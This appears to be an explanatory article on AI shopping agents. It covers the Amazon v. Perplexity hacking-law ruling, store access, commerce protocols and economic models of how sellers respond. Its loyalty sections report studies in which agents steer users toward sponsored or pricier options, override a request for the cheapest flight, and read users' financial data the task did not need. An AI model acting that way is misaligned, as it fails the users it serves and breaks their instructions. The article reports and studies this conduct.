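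The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, threw out the injunction. To win under the CFAA, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Judge Milan Smith, writing for the three judges in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), needed to consider only whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers. He concluded that it was probably the user, with the Assistant's help, who had accessed them, and not Perplexity.

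Perplexity had compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card number without anyone thinking that Apple has visited the store. Amazon answered that Safari doesn't decide where to click. It argued that Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant, so Perplexity should be responsible for what the Assistant does.

Each company also relied on a precedent. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same court held Power Ventures liable for causing messages to go out through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook users had agreed. But the judges assumed that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's computers, and considered only whether it had permission. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a district court found no liability for a browser extension that recorded pages Facebook had already sent to its users, but Comet does more than record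 pages.

Neither case quite fit, so Smith went back to the statute. The Supreme Court has defined access as entering a computer system. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does so without authorisation, which means a person or a company, and the Assistant is neither. Perplexity is a company, but its servers only receive screenshots from the user's computer and send instructions back to it, and that alone does not amount to entering Amazon's computers. The CFAA is also a criminal law, so courts resolve real ambiguities in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were breaking it, the shoppers who switched on the Assistant might be guilty of helping.

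The judges were unconvinced by Amazon's evidence of harm. Only one of the security risks its expert listed involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. The judges considered a worse shopping experience a rather abstract harm, and thought it unclear how much users who had chosen the Assistant would blame it for that experience. They added that an injunction would "impair consumer choice".

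Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

### What Amazon can still do

The ruling is narrow. The judges stressed that they were deciding what "access" means for Comet on the evidence before them. They did not decide whether Amazon's permission was necessary or whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, and they noted in a footnote that Amazon may still control access through its terms of service.

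Amazon took that route within weeks. On September 20 it began blocking Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent broke the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin points out that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law.

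Contract claims have worked against companies that collect data from websites. LinkedIn failed to stop the analytics company hiQ with the CFAA, but a judge found in 2022 that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. In 2021 a Texas judge ordered the travel site Kiwi.com to stop selling Southwest Airlines' tickets in breach of Southwest's terms. Those defendants had accepted the terms by using the sites. With Comet, it is the customer who has agreed to Amazon's terms, so Amazon may have to argue that Perplexity induces its customers to break them. Amazon could also close the accounts of customers who use agents without going to court, and few would risk losing their order history and Prime membership to save a few minutes of shopping.

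In the amended complaint, Amazon also disputes the facts, saying that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicts something the company told the appeal court. If Amazon can show that Perplexity controls the Assistant more closely than the judges believed, it could revive the hacking claim, because Smith expressly left open whether a different record would change the outcome. Amazon also alleges that in 2024 an earlier Perplexity tool, Buy with Pro, placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity itself managed (Retail Insight Network). It would be hard to argue that only the user was accessing Amazon in those cases. The court does not appear to have ruled on the amended complaint yet.

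Muse may be more exposed to a hacking claim than Comet because its browser runs on Meta's computers, which contact Amazon's. The CFAA may therefore still matter for Muse, although Manic treats it as "gone" after August. Meta could reply that users direct its computers much as they would their own. A court would then have to choose between that argument and *Power Ventures*, in which users' consent did not protect a company that carried on after a warning. The distinction matters little to shoppers, who give the same instruction and get the same product, but it could greatly affect which agents survive, since an agent in the cloud can keep working when the user's laptop is closed.

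Courts elsewhere in the United States don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit either. In 2024 a Delaware jury found that Booking.com had broken the CFAA by inducing another company to access Ryanair's website without authorisation. The judge overturned the verdict in January 2025, but only because Ryanair had not proved $5,000 of loss.

### Why some shops let agents in

Suppose a shop makes $3 on the goods in a typical order, and another $2 from advertisements and add-ons when a person browses. An order through an agent earns it only $3. If the shop blocks agents, some of their users will order from it themselves, earning it $5 per order, and the rest will buy elsewhere. Blocking is more profitable if more than 60% of those users order themselves. Amazon can reasonably expect most of its regular customers to do so, but a little-known shop can't.

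Retailers have divided roughly as this suggests. Shopify, whose software runs online shops for many small businesses, welcomed Muse in the same week that Amazon banned it, according to *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026). Shopify has also opened a catalogue of a billion listings to shoppers' agents. Target lets agents browse in some cases and blocks them in others. In *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, EMARKETER expects small shops to accept agents' traffic if it leads to sales, even at the risk of a race to the bottom on price.

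If agents compare prices so well that the shop's $3 in the calculation above falls to $1, blocking them becomes profitable once 20% of their users would come themselves. Shops therefore have the most reason to block the agents that are best at finding low prices. Shoppers lose less if the shop that blocks their agent is expensive anyway, but the agent can't check whether it is.

### The approved channels

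Many sellers would rather agents use a channel the seller controls. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025. Google followed in January 2026 with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which it developed with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. Each protocol defines a standard set of messages, so that an agent doesn't have to navigate pages designed for people.

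| | ACP (OpenAI and Stripe) | UCP (Google and partners) |
|---|---|---|
| What the shop sends | A list of products with prices and stock, then delivery options and a total at checkout | The functions it supports, current prices, delivery options and a total |
| What the agent sends | The items, the buyer's contact details and address, and a payment token | Its own identity, the items, delivery and payment details and, if the buyer agrees, a link to their account with the shop |
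| Who sets the price | The shop | The shop |
| Who may take part | Anyone can adopt the standard, but OpenAI decides which shops can sell in ChatGPT | Anyone can adopt the standard, but Google decides which shops can sell in its products |

Buyers' agents can find the full price more easily because the shop's computer calculates the total, including tax and delivery, before the agent pays. The payment token in ACP works only for one shop and up to a fixed amount, which limits the damage if someone steals it.

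An independent agent gains less because, although it can use either standard without paying Google or OpenAI, each shop still chooses which agents to answer. A shop can also leave out its cheapest products, or support searching but not cancelling. An agent that identifies itself also reveals that the buyer is probably comparing prices, and the shop might respond with a better offer or refuse to quote.

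The sharpest public argument has been about personalised offers. In January 2026 Lindsay Owens, the head of Groundwork Collaborative, attacked Google's plans for "personalized upselling", which she took to mean using people's chats to overcharge them. Google replied that upselling means showing people more expensive products they might like. It said it prohibits showing a higher price on Google than on the retailer's own site, and that its Direct Offers could only lower a price.

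Google's answer deals with only one kind of overcharging, because its rule stops the headphone shop from quoting Ada $80 through Google if the shop's website lists the headphones at $70. The shop could still list them at $70 for everybody and send Ben a $30 discount through Google's AI, just as it could under a ban on personal price increases. It could also steer Ada to a $70 pair instead of a $40 one. Neither protocol requires a shop to quote two buyers the same total. The shop's computer calculates each total separately, and the shop may know who is asking.

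Linking accounts is optional in UCP, so if a shop sells to guests, an agent can still check the price both as a guest and from the user's account. This depends on whether Google, or another company that makes the agent, wants it to check both.

### A legal right of access

Supporters of a right of access would require shops to let a person's authorised agent look at prices and place orders on the same terms as the person. The nearest working example is open banking. Since 2018, Britain's largest banks have had to let authorised firms read a customer's account data and start payments if the customer agrees, through a standard interface and without charge. In the US, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule in 2024 that would have given customers a similar right over their data. It reopened the rule the next year, and a court blocked its enforcement.

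The ACCESS Act, a bill first introduced in the US Senate in 2019, comes closer to the idea of an agent. It would let people appoint an outside company, registered with the FTC, to manage their accounts on the largest communications platforms. Congress has not passed it, and it was written with social networks in mind. Open banking also requires less of a bank than a right to use a buyer's agent would require of a shop. A bank has to hand over the customer's own records, while a shop would have to serve software it would rather turn away.

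Fraud is the most serious objection to making shops admit agents. A thief with stolen card numbers could send out a thousand agents as easily as one, and the shop would have fewer ways to stop them. Britain's banks deal only with firms that the regulator has authorised, and a law on shopping agents could set the same limit. Agents would then have to identify themselves, as Amazon wants. Identification alone would make them easier to block or overcharge, so the requirement is fair to buyers only if the law also stops shops from charging agents more or hiding offers from them.

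The cost of agents' requests is easier to handle, because a law could let shops limit the number of requests or charge for them above some threshold. If each request costs a shop a fifth of a cent, an agent that collects thirteen quotes for a hotel room costs the hotels less than three cents in total. But an agent that checks a single price every minute for a month makes 43,200 requests, which cost the shop about $86. The law would also have to let shops stop abuse that adds nothing to their computing costs. In October The Verge found that people could use Muse to stop others from buying goods on The RealReal, a second-hand designer shop, by repeatedly adding the goods to a cart.

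The free-riding objection is that agents would use what a shop pays for and buy elsewhere. Amazon spends money on collecting reviews and removing fake ones. If agents read them and then order from a cheaper shop, Amazon has less reason to bother, and the cheaper shop never had to. Shoppers already do this by hand, but agents would do it every time. A narrower right, covering prices, fees, terms, orders and cancellations but not reviews, would avoid most of the problem. It would also leave the agent to judge quality from other sources. (Some would go further and make sellers publish their prices for any software to read.)

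Not every agent with such a right would act in the buyer's interest. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, and a law that forced Amazon to admit Meta's agent, Muse, would partly move shoppers from one advertising business to another. Legislators could limit the right to agents that owe their users a duty of loyalty, but someone would have to check that the agents complied. Consumer Reports wants agents to have that duty in any case.

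## Whether AI agents buy well and stay loyal

An AI agent can fail its user in two ways, even if every shop gives it access. It may make mistakes, such as missing the cheaper of two identical products. Or it may be disloyal, consistently making choices that favour a seller or the agent's maker, or that follow a guess about the user instead of what the user asked for. Competence and loyalty need separate tests, because a more capable model should make fewer mistakes but won't necessarily be more loyal.

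### Finding the better product

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tests what agents choose in a mock online shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. The agent gets a screenshot showing each product's price, rating and number of reviews, and picks one to buy. The products came from Amazon and ranged from toothpaste to washing machines.

The latest models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, made almost no errors in the easiest tests, where the user wanted a particular colour or brand, or a product within a budget. They did worse on dominance tests, in which one product is slightly cheaper or better rated than the others and otherwise identical. When one price was only slightly lower, GPT-4.1 chose the wrong product about 9% of the time. With a 1% discount, the older GPT-4o failed more than 25% of the time and Claude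 Sonnet 3.5 more than 63%. When one product's rating was 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4.1 failed about 15% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 29%. Larger differences led to fewer errors.

Such errors cost users very little. If an agent misses a 1% discount on $70 headphones 9% of the time, its user loses an average of about 6 cents per purchase.

### Position, labels and ratings

Most real choices have no single right answer, so Allouah and colleagues also asked the agents for a product that would suit a typical person. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels to estimate the effect of each. The table applies their estimates to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

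| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the bottom row to the top | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Gets the shop's "Overall Pick" label | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Price falls by 10% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Gets a "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |

The agents reacted to price about as strongly as human shoppers do. But a seller would gain more from raising its rating by 0.1 stars than from cutting its price by 10%. With GPT-4.1, the higher rating would let the seller charge 67% more without losing sales. That is a large premium for a small difference in rating, and it gives sellers a strong reason to buy fake reviews.

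All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The bias also persisted when the agents received a plain text list instead of a screenshot, so the new shopping protocols probably won't remove it. Telling agents to put price first did make them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the shop's own pick.

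The agents dislike sponsored products, but a seller that pays for advertising usually gets a better position as well as the label. By these estimates, paying for a move to the top row would raise a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 20% with GPT-4.1, even with the label attached, but would barely change it with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Shops may therefore still be able to charge sellers for access to customers who never look at the page themselves.

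A product's position in a list may matter less when an agent reasons more about the choice. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared five language models with human shoppers over 7,000 sessions. The agents looked at more products than people did and were less put off by a low position, though they tended to skip the middle of the list. Position affected their final choices mainly when their reasoning effort was set low. But more reasoning takes more computing, so the maker of a cheap or free agent has reason to keep the setting low.

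Agents that deal with sellers by message have another weakness. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents exchanged messages with agents for restaurants and contractors. The best models came close to the ideal result only under ideal search conditions, and they did much worse as the market grew. Every model tended to accept the first proposal it received, so replying quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. In the earlier hotel example, an agent that took the first quote would pay $150 on average, as much as a traveller who didn't search.

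### Sellers that write for agents

Allouah and colleagues also tested whether a seller could exploit the agents' preferences. They picked one product in each category and had a second model rewrite its description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. They then repeated the 200 purchases, changing nothing else.

The rewritten product's share of sales rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In three quarters of the cases, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. But a phone cover gained 23.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a mousepad gained 21.8 with GPT-4.1. These sellers gained sales without improving the product or cutting its price, although a better description can tell an agent something useful. The experiment changed only one seller's description at a time, and the gains might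 shrink if rivals rewrote theirs too.

### Whether newer models still fail

The biases persisted in at least one newer generation of models. In a later poster, also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report results for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. A product's position affected its chances of being chosen, in ways that differed between models. The sponsored label reduced those chances and the shop's endorsement raised them. Sellers could still gain by rewriting their descriptions.

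Other tests had similar results. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab ran more than 80,000 shopping experiments on 17 agents, changing prices, ratings and psychological nudges. They concluded in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* that agents are "strongly biased choosers", even though agents don't share the mental limits behind human biases. At least some newer models are better at shopping overall. In tests from November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 28.1% on the shopping tasks in *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), compared with 15.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

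AI companies have since released much stronger models, so these failure rates are a poor guide to how newer models perform. Simple dominance errors are the most likely to have disappeared. Hidden fees are still a problem, since GPT-5.6 made the wrong purchase in more than half of the late-fee tests described earlier.

### When the agent's operator favours a seller

The simplest test of loyalty is to give an agent a reason to favour one seller. Wu and colleagues tested 23 models under instructions that gently favoured sponsored flights. Most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) later extended the experiment.

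Users could largely prevent this with a counter-prompt. The best of the four tested, a short request for a table, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. But people are unlikely to use a counter-prompt if they don't know that the agent has been told to favour a sponsor. Those instructions came from the company running the assistant, so the same model could favour sponsors in one company's app but not in another's.

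### Thirty-two people called Alex

Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, looked for disloyalty in AI agents that had not been told to be disloyal. They invented 32 users, all called Alex, whose finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood were each either good or bad. Every combination appeared once, so the groups of 16 rich and 16 poor users matched in every respect except finances.

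Each Alex asked for a flight from Denver to Chicago, a health insurance plan or a PhD programme in computer science. The agent searched a fixed list of 200 options, with the same prices for everyone, and recommended five. In the main runs, it could look up Alex's profile but didn't have to. In other runs, it could read Alex's emails or had no personal information. The researchers tested 13 models in about 325,000 runs and measured the gap between the average prices recommended to rich and poor users.

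| Model | Flight | Insurance, per month | PhD, per year | Flight, finances hidden | Flight, emails only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 | $4 | $59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | too few valid runs | $17 | $91 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 | $1 | $55 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 | –$11 | $23 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 | –$1 | $41 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 | –$2 | $5 |

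Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to richer users in every category with enough valid runs. Larger models were no better. For flights, the price gap between recommendations to richer and poorer users was $13 for GPT-5-nano, $74 for GPT-5-mini and $107 for GPT-5, although the newer GPT-5.5 had a slightly smaller gap than GPT-5. GPT-5-nano looked up users' finances in 87% of runs but barely used them when recommending flights.

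Rich users accounted for most of the gap. When the agent had personal data, the flights it recommended cost an average of $85 more for rich users and $51 less for poor users than when it knew nothing about Alex. The insurance it recommended cost $172 a month more for rich users and only $14 less for poor ones, and the $14 difference could be due to chance. The buyer's own agent was doing what would be called steering if a travel site did it.

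### Why the gap may not mean harm

Priyanshu and colleagues measured prices, but people sometimes want the more expensive option. Rich users got direct flights and better cabins, which many of them would have chosen anyway, and a poor traveller may prefer not to see $800 fares.

The insurance results are harder to defend. Agents tended to recommend plans with more cover and lower deductibles (the part of a bill that the customer pays) to rich users. These users need the extra cover less than people living from one paycheck to the next, because they can pay an unexpected medical bill from their savings. However, they may also have valued a wider choice of doctors.

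Runs in which Alex asked for the cheapest flight are a clearer test, because the user has said what they want. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. The gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. Rich and poor users made the same request, so the gaps aren't explained by agents listing four alternatives after the cheapest flight, though that would raise both averages above the lowest fare, $91. The models rarely mentioned that they had weighed price against anything else.

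Claude Opus 4.8 did much better in these runs. Its $198 gap is an average over four kinds of request: any flight, the cheapest, the most comfortable, and one under $200. When the user asked for the cheapest flight, the gap shrank by about nine tenths, to about $20, which is still more than a fifth of the cheapest fare. The evidence that an agent overrode its user's instructions is therefore strong for Gemini 2.5 Flash and much weaker for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5. The users were invented and made one request each, so the experiment can't show how agents treat people they have worked with for months.

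### Hiding the user's finances

When the researchers hid financial data from the agents, the gap almost disappeared. Hiding other facts left most of the gap in place and sometimes widened it. When they hid employment, GPT-5.5's insurance gap grew from $122 to $171 a month, and Claude Opus 4.8's grew from $284 to $317.

This result may make privacy settings look more effective than they are, because the experiment's design almost guaranteed it. A wealthy Alex was as likely to work hourly shifts as to be an executive, so the other facts revealed nothing about wealth. With finances hidden, the agents could not tell rich users from poor ones, and the gap between the two groups had to disappear. The agents could still have recommended more expensive flights to executives, which this measure would not have detected. Real people's jobs and neighbourhoods reveal something about their wealth, so hiding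 a bank balance would probably protect them less.

Emails can also reveal the wealth of a user who leaves the income field of a profile blank, and users are unlikely to delete every email about tax. In runs without a profile, each user had an inbox of ten emails, with the same subject lines for rich and poor users. Agents that could open all ten showed about a third of the usual gap on flights. Agents that could open only two sometimes showed a larger gap than with the full profile, such as $248 for Claude Opus 4.8. When limited to two emails, Gemini 2.5 Flash opened the two financial ones in 97% of runs.

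### What an agent gives away to the seller

An agent that follows its instructions perfectly can still help the seller, because the way it shops reveals what kind of buyer it represents. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had an agent buy headphones from a seller's agent that offered five models priced from $50 to $400. In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer's agent had a description of its user, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or an audiophile who had spent thousands on equipment. In the other half, it had a maximum budget and instructions to keep it secret. A third agent then read each conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay. Claude Haiku 4.5 played all three parts.

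Alavi and Nozari had assigned each description a willingness to pay of between $50 and $500. For every extra $100 in that figure, the third agent's estimate rose by $100 on average. With secret budgets, it rose by only $21. Removing clues to the user's job and lifestyle from the transcripts only reduced the rise from $100 to $93, because the agent's questions were enough to reveal roughly what the user would pay. The student's agent, for instance, asked whether better noise cancelling was really worth another $40.

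The experiment probably overstates how easily sellers could infer real customers' willingness to pay. The third agent had to recognise vivid types played by another copy of the same model, and the "true" figures came from the researchers themselves. The seller's agent also didn't use the estimates to change its prices. But the results cast doubt on the hope that agents could get better prices by choosing what to reveal to each shop. An agent that chats with a seller may reveal its user's willingness to pay without stating it. Alavi and Nozari argue that telling the agent to be discreet won't solve this, because it reveals the information simply by doing its job. They suggest changing the system instead, for example by sending requests through an anonymising intermediary or rotating profiles, though the agent would then suit its user less well.

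An agent that reads listed prices and places an order without a conversation reveals less to the seller and avoids bargaining with a better negotiator. Alavi and Nozari cite Zhu and colleagues (2025), who found that language models differ greatly in how well they negotiate, and that agents sometimes overspent or accepted unreasonable deals.

Suppose a buyer values a sofa at $1,000 and a shop would sell it for $600. If two equally good agents split the $400 difference, the buyer pays $800. If the shop's agent negotiates well enough to win three quarters of it, the buyer pays $900. The shop won't always have the better model, since the maker of a buyer's agent can often rent the same one. And if another shop lists the sofa at $820, even a buyer's agent that negotiates poorly can refuse to pay $900.

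### A duty of loyalty, audits and spending rules

A legal duty of loyalty would work best against paid steering. A company that tells its agent to push a sponsored flight at twice the price would clearly breach it. The results in *Et Tu, Brute?* are harder to address because nobody paid or told the agents to recommend expensive flights, so a duty that only banned conflicts of interest would not cover them. A duty to follow the user's instructions would cover the $336 flights that Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended to people who wanted the cheapest. But when Alex just asks for a flight, a court would have to decide what he really wanted, and a rich Alex would have no reason to complain because he never sees what a poor Alex was offered.

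Independent auditors could see both by inventing matched users, as Priyanshu and colleagues did, and comparing the results. Given how much the recommended fares varied, auditors would need about 100 requests from each group for an 80% chance of detecting GPT-5.5's $92 gap on flights. They would need fewer than 20 for Claude Opus 4.8, and more than 3,000 for a $13 gap like GPT-5-nano's, though a gap that small matters much less. *TourMart* (2026) offers a tool for auditing AI travel agents that may favour options paying a commission.

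An audit must cover the finished product, including its operator's instructions, because a test of the underlying model alone would miss paid steering. Auditors would have to repeat it after every update. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. Allouah and colleagues want evaluators to publish each agent's biases on public dashboards. These would help people choose an agent, but sellers would also learn from them which rating or position to pay for.

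Limiting the data an agent sees would prevent some steering. Six of the 13 models in *Et Tu, Brute?* looked up the user's finances in every main run, although nothing required them to. Priyanshu and colleagues argue that using an email about someone's pension to choose a flight breaches privacy even if the user ends up happier. An agent booking a flight needs dates, airports and luggage, so it could work without access to the user's inbox. A good insurance recommendation, however, depends on the user's health and on how large a bill they could afford. Permissions that vary with the task would therefore work better than a single list of forbidden facts.

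Spending rules are the easiest remedy for users to adopt. When Alex asked for a flight under $200, the price gap between rich and poor almost disappeared for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is partly because flights under $200 can't differ by more than $109 when the cheapest costs $91. But a limit doesn't make an agent look for the lowest price. If Ada sets a limit of $70, her agent can still pay $70 for headphones that cost $50 elsewhere.

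A stricter rule would have the agent buy the cheapest product that meets Ada's requirements, and ask her before spending more. Ordinary software can enforce this by sorting the offers by price and blocking any purchase that breaks the rule. The sorting would account for even a 1% discount, and a product's row on the page wouldn't affect the result. The software could also withhold Ada's limit from the model that exchanges messages with the seller, so the model couldn't reveal it. But the software can only sort the prices it is given, so it could still rank the wrong pair of headphones first if a fee appears only at the last step.

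## Who keeps the savings once sellers respond

An agent that can access every shop, makes no mistakes and acts only in its user's interest will save that user money, but the saving per user may shrink once many people have one. A car rental company has no reason to change its prices because one customer's agent cancels an extra that most people forget about. If half its customers have such agents, the company loses income it was counting on and will try to recover it elsewhere. Most tests of agents leave out this response. In the gift card experiment by Lu and colleagues, for instance, the researchers controlled how prices appeared, so sellers could not react to the assistant.

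### A fee that only some people pay

A contingent fee is a charge that an alert buyer can avoid and an inattentive buyer pays. Huang and Xiao's account of how such fees move money between customers comes from Gabaix and Laibson's 2006 paper on hidden add-ons and Armstrong and Vickers's 2012 paper on contingent charges. In a simple version, a rental costs the company $80 and every customer pays a $10 fee. If competition makes companies just break even, the listed price is $70.

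Now agents let half the customers avoid the fee. The fee brings in an average of $5 a rental instead of $10, so the listed price must rise to $75. Agent users pay $75, which is $5 less than before. Everyone else pays $85 including the fee, which is $5 more.

More generally, if a share a of customers avoid a fee f on a rental that costs c, companies break even when the listed price p satisfies

p + (1 − a)f = c

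Each agent user then saves (1 − a)f, and everyone else pays af more. The gains and losses cancel out, so customers as a whole save nothing.

| Customers with agents | Listed price | Agent users pay | Everyone else pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $70.00 | | $80.00 |
| 1% | $70.10 | $70.10 | $80.10 |
| 50% | $75.00 | $75.00 | $85.00 |
| 90% | $79.00 | $79.00 | $89.00 |
| All | $80.00 | $80.00 | |

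The first users save almost the whole fee, and the saving shrinks as others join them. Even a large randomised trial could overstate the saving. If researchers gave agents to a random half of customers and later compared the two halves, they would find that agent users paid $10 less, but only $5 of that would be a saving, because the agents would also have made everyone else pay $5 more.

A rival could drop the fee and charge a flat $80, but it would struggle to attract anyone. Agent users already pay $75. The others pay $85 with the fee and would save $5 by switching, but they compare listed prices, so the rival looks $5 more expensive. If the rival explains the hidden fee to them, they may learn to avoid it and stay where they are. A rule requiring all-in prices might not help either, because it may cover only compulsory fees, and customers can avoid this one.

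The example assumes that companies have no profit to give up, keep the fee at $10, and respond only by raising the listed price. Real companies can also drop the fee or make it harder to avoid.

### Six rental companies that could react

Huang and Xiao built their simulated car rental market to see what sellers would do with those choices. Each market has six companies and 200 renters, 40 of whom rent in any period. A day's rental costs the company $80. Companies list daily rates of about $70 and make up the difference with two fees. One is a charge of up to $12 for a preselected extra, which an assistant can cancel online. The other is a refuelling charge of up to $15, which only the renter can avoid, by filling the tank before returning the car.

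A language model runs each company. It receives the company's accounts and a pricing tool's advice, then sets the two fees, how prominently to show them, and a daily rate within 10% of the tool's figure. It can also make cancelling harder. It receives no information about which renters have assistants.

After eight periods without assistants, Huang and Xiao copied each market and ran the copies for another 24 periods. Some copies had no assistants, and in others half the renters got one. Some of the companies facing assistants could adapt, while others had to keep their old terms. A tenth of the renters got no assistant in any copy. All the copies had the same renters and random draws, so a difference between them is mostly due to the assistants or the companies' response.

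Huang and Xiao also made a forecast in advance, using a version of the market with fixed rules in place of the language models. The table compares the forecast with the average across 30 markets in the last eight periods, when assistants could cancel the extra themselves.

| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per day for assisted renters | $5.60 | $8.70 |
| Rise in the listed daily rate | $9.60 | $4.40 |
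| Share of lost fee revenue that companies recovered | 66% | 55% |
| Extra cost per day for unassisted renters | $3.60 | $0.40 |

When companies had to keep their old terms, renters with assistants spent $13.70 a day less than they would have without them. Once companies could change their terms, the saving fell to $8.70 a day, so companies took back about a third of the original saving.

Of that $8.70, only $5.00 came from cheaper rentals. The other $3.70 came from avoiding missed bookings. Without assistants, renters failed to book a car on about 15% of days and paid $120 for taxis instead, which almost never happened with assistants. Real people who need a car seldom forget to book it, so this part of the saving may not carry over to them. If it was about the same size before companies adapted, the saving on the rentals themselves fell from about $10 to $5, meaning companies took back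 half of it, as in the fee example.

The result for unassisted renters is very different from the example. Their listed rate was $4.40 higher, but their spending rose by only about $0.40 a day, mainly because companies lowered their fees for everybody. The 95% interval runs from a saving of $0.60 to an increase of $1.30. The share of unassisted rentals charged for the extra was 30 percentage points lower, which at the full $12 would save those renters an average of $3.60 a rental. Companies also did not recover all the fee revenue they lost, so some of the assisted renters' saving came from the companies rather than from other customers.

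The interval rules out the forecast of $3.60, but not a small harm. In the first ten markets, unassisted renters paid $1.70 a day more, and the interval for that estimate only just excluded zero. In the next twenty, they paid about $0.30 less. Prices were still changing at the end of the simulation, so the averages don't describe a settled market.

### How much depends on the sellers

Huang and Xiao compared seven versions of the market, changing who or what played each part. Unassisted renters tended to lose more in versions where they had paid more in fees before the assistants arrived. In the rule-based forecast, they had paid $12.70 a day in fees, and they lost $3.60. In a version where a second family of language models played every part, fees were low before the assistants arrived, and unassisted renters saved $4.70. Only these two versions had a clear effect, since the interval includes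 zero in the other five.

Replacing only the companies' language model eliminated most fees. The new model charged none 87% of the time. In another test, Huang and Xiao told the companies in six markets that the pricing tool would set their fees. The companies then charged no fees 89% of the time, up from 19%. Assisted renters' average saving over the 24 periods fell from $10.40 to $5.10 because they had fewer fees to avoid.

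The results change so much with the seller's software that they are a poor basis for predicting what Hertz would do. The renters also read the small print far more often than real people do, which gives companies a reason to be open about their fees. On average, 5.6 of the six companies qualified for a badge that required them to list both fees and put no obstacles in the way of cancelling.

Companies behaved worse when Huang and Xiao replaced the renters with simple programs that don't read. Half the companies then obstructed cancellation, and unassisted renters paid an estimated $5.60 a day more, though this is one of the versions where the interval around the estimate includes zero. Real renters are probably closer to these programs than to the renters they replaced, at least in how much they read.

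Sellers can also protect their revenue by making cancellation harder. When renters had to cancel by phone, assistants succeeded only 13% of the time. A company that can insist on a phone call doesn't need to raise its listed rate. It keeps its fees, agent users save very little, and nobody else pays more.

### When agents protect people who don't have one

Agents that compare prices can have the opposite effect on other customers. Suppose a hotel room costs $80 to provide and 100 travellers want one. Travellers without agents will pay $200 rather than look elsewhere. Those with agents know of a similar room nearby for $120 and won't pay more than that. The hotel must charge everyone the same price.

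If 20 travellers have agents, the hotel earns $9,600 by charging $200 to the other 80, and only $4,000 by charging everyone $120, so it keeps the price at $200 and loses the agent users. If 80 have agents, a price of $200 earns just $2,400, so the hotel does better at $120. The hotel switches to the lower price once more than two thirds of travellers have agents. Travellers without agents then save $80 each because enough others have them.

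This protection disappears if the hotel can tell the two groups apart, since it can then offer agents $120 and charge everyone else $200. The approved shopping protocols, in which agents identify themselves, would make it easier to tell them apart. Huang and Xiao cite a simulation in which airlines kept collecting fees that they revealed late, but only from people who booked for themselves.

Yann Delaprez and Ali Hortaçsu study a market with two sellers in *The Welfare Impact of Delegating Choice to Large Language Models* (2026). According to Huang and Xiao's summary, delegation moves surplus between people who delegate and people who don't, because both groups face the same price. Which group gains should depend on how the models choose. The hotel's guests benefit because agents are more sensitive to price than the travellers they replace. But an agent that will pay a lot more for a slightly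 better rating, as some did in the mock shop described earlier, could push up the price for everyone, including people who shop for themselves.

The assumption that sellers charge everyone the same price may not last. If a hotel can infer from an agent's questions what each traveller would pay, as in Alavi and Nozari's experiment, it can charge different prices even among agent users.

### Cheaper search and better-informed search

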